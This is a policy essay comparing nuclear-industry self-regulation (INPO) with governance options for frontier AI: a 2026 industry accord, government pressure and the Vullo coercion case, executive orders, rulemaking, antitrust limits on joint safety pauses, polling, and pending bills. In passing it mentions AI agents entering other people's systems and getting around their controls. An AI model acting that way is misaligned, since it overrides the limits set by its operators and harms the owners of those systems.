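The strongest case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that operated American nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. INPO still exists, and it wrote a section of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants.

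INPO reviews each American reactor about every two years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The review team includes INPO's own experts and people who run other companies' plants, who can recognize good work and take useful ideas back to their own plants. The chief executive of the company under review hears the criticism in person.

INPO also gives each plant a numerical grade. It keeps its reports confidential, but it can take concerns about a badly performing company to the board, and its pressure can lead to new executives or even a shutdown, according to a presentation from CSIS, a Washington research center. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, but it received more authority after senior executives reviewed it.

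A poor grade can cost money too. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the ways it holds members accountable. The federal Price-Anderson Act also makes nuclear plant owners share some of the cost of a serious accident at any plant. Devanney, a blogger who prefers INPO's inspectors to the government's, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Membership is voluntary in law, but a company would therefore have great difficulty leaving.

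INPO also has a regulator behind it, the NRC, which can order a plant to close. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to share its assessment of a plant with the commission. In one case, the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered a shutdown. A company that ignores INPO therefore risks a shutdown as well as the disapproval of its peers.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* described INPO as a surprising success. The title refers to the companies' reason for cooperating, which was that another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. But it is hard to measure how much of the improvement in safety came from INPO, because every American nuclear operator belonged and researchers had no non-members to compare them with, as King and Lenox did. The government also changed its own oversight after the Three Mile Island accident.

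INPO's success does not justify removing the regulator. When the NRC considered replacing some of its inspections with companies' self-assessments, the Union of Concerned Scientists used the agency's records to argue in *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* that government inspectors were still needed. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a presidential commission considered an INPO-style body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

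### What AI companies share with these industries

King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programs often have impartial outsiders who check compliance, and that pressure from governments or campaign groups keeps members following the rules. The nuclear case suggests that it also helps to have a small group of companies that share a reputation and would each lose something valuable by leaving.

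| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | Members assessed themselves | INPO and the NRC both inspect plants | Outsiders test some models; signers of the 2026 accord promised to hire auditors |
| Credible threat of law | New laws gradually covered the same activities | The NRC can close a plant | States and the EU can penalize companies; no federal agency licenses models |
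| Few members with a shared reputation | Up to 160 companies in the King and Lenox study | 27 members at one point | Six companies signed the accord |
| Benefits lost by leaving | Membership of the trade association | Insurance and the support of other operators | Mostly the goodwill of officials and customers |

AI companies resemble INPO's members most in how few they are. Six companies can watch each other more easily than 160 can, and a disaster caused by one could bring new laws for all of them. But they only partly share a reputation. A customer who distrusts one developer can move to another, so one company's accident may bring business to its competitors.

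When nuclear operators created INPO, government regulation protected many of them from competition, so an operator could share a better safety procedure without losing customers to the company it helped. But an AI developer that shows a competitor how it controls its best model may reveal how the model works. Antitrust law can also make companies wary of jointly punishing a competitor, a problem King and Lenox noted in the chemical industry.

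AI companies do face the threat of legal action, but it is less predictable than it was for nuclear operators. The export controls that shut off two Anthropic models in June 2026 are a tool for emergencies, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission continuously oversees every nuclear plant and can act on an ordinary safety failure.

Progress is also much harder to measure in AI. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required companies to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they had joined. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no equivalent record of how often each company's AI agents enter other people's systems or get around their controls. Without one, outsiders might be unable to tell whether the accord had made companies' models safer, even after the companies had followed it for ten years.

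INPO can return to the same reactor two years later to see whether the operators have fixed a problem, but a review every two years would miss most AI models. Auditors could instead examine a company's methods between releases, though each new model would still need its own tests.

Developers would also need a reason to stay in an AI version of INPO. Insurance could provide one if customers refused to buy from uninsured developers and insurers charged much more to companies that failed inspections. But a catastrophe might cost more than insurers could pay, as Anthropic has warned its investors. The Price-Anderson Act addresses a similar problem in nuclear power by making plant owners share the cost of an accident, which gives each company a financial reason to care about the others' safety. No comparable federal law applies to AI developers.

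## Who has the right to set the terms

No federal agency has the authority over frontier AI that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over nuclear plants, so companies, presidents and legislators have each claimed the right to write the rules. Effectiveness alone doesn't settle which of them has that right, because an elected legislature can pass a useless rule and a company can write a good one about risks it had no right to impose on others.

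### Who consents to a voluntary rule

Supporters of voluntary arrangements first appeal to consent, since a company that helped write a rule can't complain that officials imposed it. Its engineers also know more about its models than officials do, and it can correct a bad rule quickly. A regulation written in 2023 might have focused on what chatbots say and overlooked agents that break into other people's networks.

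The American Enterprise Institute's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* defends such informal rules, often called soft law, because Congress has fallen behind technology and the agencies it relies on are overwhelmed. This explains why companies fill the gap, but it doesn't show that they have the right to decide how much danger others should accept, including companies like Hugging Face, which never agreed to OpenAI's safety framework.

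Defenders can answer that voluntary rules leave other people's rights intact, since victims can still sue and legislators can act if the promises fail. But *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), a law review article, explains why the government may act too late. Agencies need a lot of information to justify a rule, so they wait. Meanwhile, the new industry consolidates and gains enough political influence to block regulation. The article proposes letting agencies temporarily halt a risky technology while they organize experiments to learn about its dangers.

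Frontier AI only partly fits this pattern, because the industry has not been able to stop three states and the European Union from passing laws.

### Government by threat

Companies sometimes volunteer because officials have hinted at harsher measures. In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defended such threats, by which he meant warnings in letters, speeches or private meetings that an agency may act unless a company changes what it does. He thought they worked best when an industry was changing quickly and the facts were unclear, and were much harder to justify in a settled industry. Without threats, he argued, an agency must either write a long-lasting rule based on poor information or leave the public unrepresented while the industry forms its habits.

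One of his examples was a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. Powell told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms," including customers' freedom to use the applications they chose, though no regulation required the companies to do so. The commission then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. In less than a month, the company settled and paid $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

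Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, pointed out that courts later found the commission had no authority to make internet rules of this kind, so Madison River had paid for going against a speech. Brito also thought Wu had offered a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can investigate, hold workshops or use emergency rulemaking. Officials who know too little to write a good rule may also know too little to make a good threat. A company can't safely ignore an agency that it will have to deal with for years.

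The events of June 2026 support both Wu and Brito. The government's interventions over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 ended within weeks. Officials could hardly have written and repealed a regulation that quickly, which supports Wu's argument for flexibility. But neither company could consult a published standard to learn what it had to do, which was Brito's concern.

Wu's defense also weakens over time. AI in 2026 clearly meets his condition of rapid change, but officials learn something from each model they test. If they still rely on private warnings in several years, they will find it harder to argue that they don't know enough to write a rule.

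### When pressure becomes unlawful

Officials may criticize companies and try to persuade them. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court explained when pressure from officials violates the First Amendment. Maria Vullo headed the New York department that regulates banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that in 2018 she offered to overlook unrelated violations by Lloyd's of London if it stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent letters urging banks and insurers to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA.

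The justices unanimously held that, if these allegations were true, Vullo had unlawfully coerced the companies to punish the NRA's speech. Some of the NRA's insurance was illegal, but that didn't excuse the coercion, because an official may not enforce the law selectively to punish opinions she dislikes.

Several appeals courts use four factors to distinguish persuasion from coercion, according to the Congressional Research Service. These factors can be applied to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's reported warning to OpenAI in June 2026.

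| Factor | Vullo and Lloyd's, as the NRA alleged | Lutnick and OpenAI, as journalists reported |
|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | She offered leniency if Lloyd's dropped gun groups | He told Sam Altman not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without approval |
| Power over the company | She could investigate, bring charges and refer cases for prosecution | His department could impose export controls and had just done so to Anthropic |
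| How the company understood it | Lloyd's agreed to reduce its business with the NRA | OpenAI limited the release but called this voluntary |
| Mention of consequences | She would focus enforcement on the parts of Lloyd's that served the NRA | No explicit threat became public |

Lutnick's warning looks coercive on the first two factors, but *Vullo* might not help OpenAI. The case concerns threats meant to punish or suppress speech, and Lutnick could say he wanted to prevent cyberattacks. OpenAI could reply that releasing a model is speech. In a 2000 case on export controls for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But a court might treat a model's weights differently, because people write and read source code but can't read weights as an argument.

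Without a speech claim, a company would have to show that officials exceeded their powers or denied it a fair procedure. Courts usually review only final decisions, and a phone call may not count as one. Brito describes the same difficulty with warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration. When companies sued over them, the agency argued that the dispute was not ready for a court. In some cases the agency also advised government buyers to avoid a company until the problem was fixed. Many companies therefore complied.

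Anthropic had a much stronger case against the Pentagon because officials had openly attacked its public statements. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's argument that a dispute over contract terms involved no speech. She also distinguished the government's powers as a customer from its powers as a sovereign. Banning defense contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic went well beyond a customer's powers, and Lin thought officials meant to make a public example of the company to deter others.

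A company that proves coercion may still receive no damages, because officials don't have to pay them if the law was unclear when they acted. The appeals court in New York ruled for Vullo on that ground in 2025, after the Supreme Court sent the case back.

### What an election gives a president

Presidents, unlike AI companies, are elected by the public. They are also responsible for national security and can see classified information about foreign hackers. Their executive orders are normally public, so voters know whom to blame for them.

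An election can give a president a mandate on AI. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump did so. Biden had not campaigned in 2020 on making AI developers report to the government, so the repeal arguably had a better democratic basis than the order. But the platform did not mention the testing scheme, led by the National Security Agency, that Trump created after models became much better at hacking.

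A president who can make policy alone can also reverse it alone. Less than 17 months after ending Biden's mandatory reporting, Trump ordered a voluntary testing scheme. His supporters can reply that a president should change his mind when the danger changes, and that Congress had still not acted. Voters can hold him responsible only indirectly, since he can't run for a third term. They also learn little from a public order if officials keep the rules made under it secret, as they did with the August testing framework.

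Some critics thought the June order did too little. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* quotes Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, who objected that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review." The export controls on Anthropic soon went much further. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that even if the controls were justified, officials improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. A president may be unable to require testing without stretching an old law, and may then act without a fair procedure.

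### Why a slower procedure may still be better

A statute has the strongest claim to represent the public, because legislators from the whole country must vote for it. If the statute lets an agency write rules, the agency must hear objections, give reasons and defend them in court.

Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's safety law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. California can't require a better one. A federal agency with the right powers could set a minimum quality for frameworks after hearing from xAI and its critics. It could also write conflict-of-interest rules for auditors. Illinois will let companies choose and pay their own auditors, which Bullock expects to reward the auditors who cause the least trouble.

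Rulemaking is slow, though, and a two-year procedure could produce a rule about models nobody uses anymore. Emergency rulemaking helps only if Congress has already given an agency power over AI. Congress could grant that power and let the agency update the technical tests as models improve. But courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague laws, so Congress would have to specify what the agency may do.

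Public comment also favors people with time and lawyers. A large developer can submit a detailed technical analysis, while someone worried about losing a job to AI may never hear about the proposal. Brito distrusts regulators' claims to represent the public, but he prefers notice and comment to threats because the procedure limits what officials can do.

The slowness of lawmaking is a good reason to give an agency emergency powers that expire automatically, but a weak reason to have no statute. With those powers, the agency could stop a dangerous release within days, but it would still have to justify any permanent rule through the ordinary procedure.

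### People who were not in the room

The promises in the September 2026 accord could become the standard for companies that had no part in writing them. An outside audit costs a small developer a much larger share of its revenue than it costs Google. State lawmakers dealt with this by exempting smaller companies from most duties. No smaller competitor helped write the accord, so none was there to ask for a similar exemption.

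The accord poses a different problem for open-weight developers because it calls for monitoring after release. A company can monitor a model that customers use on its computers, but not a copy that someone runs on their own hardware. If customers or officials came to treat the accord as the minimum for responsible developers, they could exclude open models without debating whether they should.

Foreign governments have no vote on American policy, but American models affect their citizens, as the Medicare breach in Australia showed. The European Union is a large enough market to impose its own rules on American companies. A smaller country may have to choose between accepting American terms and losing access. Foreigners could at least comment on a proposed American regulation, but they had no such chance with the accord or the August framework.

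### When competitors agree on limits

Companies that make safety promises together may also face problems under antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint safety standards against the harm to competition. They are much harsher on competitors who agree to fix prices or limit what they sell.

An agreement among companies to warn each other about software flaws therefore carries little risk. An agreement that each will hire an auditor is also fairly safe, since they can still compete on price and quality. But an agreement not to release a stronger model for six months would restrict what customers could buy.

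Such an agreement might violate antitrust law even if it was well intended. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court answered that Congress had chosen competition, so the society could not defend its ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

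A pause could also benefit the companies financially. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so quickly, rather than because of safety. This possible motive shows why a court would be reluctant to take the companies' word about safety, though it doesn't prove their concerns are false.

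Trump's signature on the accord would not give the six companies immunity either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from oil companies, which had argued that federal officials knew about and approved of their plan to raise gasoline prices.

Congress has created some exceptions to antitrust law. When companies share information about cyber threats, a 2015 law protects them from liability, including antitrust liability, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), though political objections have held up a long-term renewal. The Defense Production Act also offers an antitrust defense to companies carrying out a voluntary agreement that the government has formally approved for national defense. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Officials used this procedure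 for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic but do not appear to have used it for AI safety.

Companies can avoid most of the antitrust problem by jointly asking Congress to impose the same limit on everyone, because antitrust law generally protects lobbying. A company can also pause on its own. But if every developer is waiting for its competitors to stop first, a law or a formally approved agreement may be the only safe way for them to stop together.

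### What voters say they want

In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between two policies. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems. Seventy-four percent didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

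Gallup's question is more informative because it included a tradeoff. Almost anyone can support "guardrails," whether they want voluntary testing or a ban on superintelligence. Still, the distrust of AI leaders makes it hard to claim that the public is content to let companies supervise themselves.

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and published the results the following April. About six in ten had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and about as many had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. This may help explain the appeal of independent testing, which doesn't require people to fully trust the government or companies.

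Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had been a major issue in the campaign. But the candidates also had positions on many other subjects, so the result doesn't show that voters chose a particular AI bill.

### What the next Congress could change

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any law requiring developers to test frontier models before release. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced.

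The most detailed proposal is a draft called the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would move the Commerce Department's testing center out of NIST and turn it into a regulator that could license outside auditors and set minimum requirements for audits. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but said Congress should not pass it as written.

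One of his objections is that the draft protects employees who report violations of federal law, but not those who report a serious danger that is legal.

His main objection concerns the draft's effect on state laws. For three years, it would override those "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock thought it would be reasonable to replace the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with stronger federal ones. But no existing federal statute uses that phrase to override state law, so courts might also strike down laws that the draft doesn't replace. Even a democratically legitimate act of Congress can leave people with less protection than before.

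Democrats plan a different approach. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and would ordinarily be in line to lead it in January. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she released principles in October that included a federal role in testing. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, reports that the party is preparing bills to require independent testing of advanced systems and address companies' liability for harm.

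Democrats may struggle to agree on one bill. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Some Republicans also want action. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. But a Republican objection blocked a different safety bill in the Senate soon afterward.

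Any bill would also need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Trump was still opposed to regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He might sign a bill that overrode state laws, so getting a federal law could mean losing the state ones.

The new majority's committees don't need the president's approval to hold hearings, subpoena company executives, or demand the text of the August framework. The administration might resist in court, but a committee has much more leverage than a nonprofit making a public records request. Congress can also attach conditions to spending bills that the president needs. None of this would require a developer to test a model, though it could show the public what companies and officials have already agreed to do.
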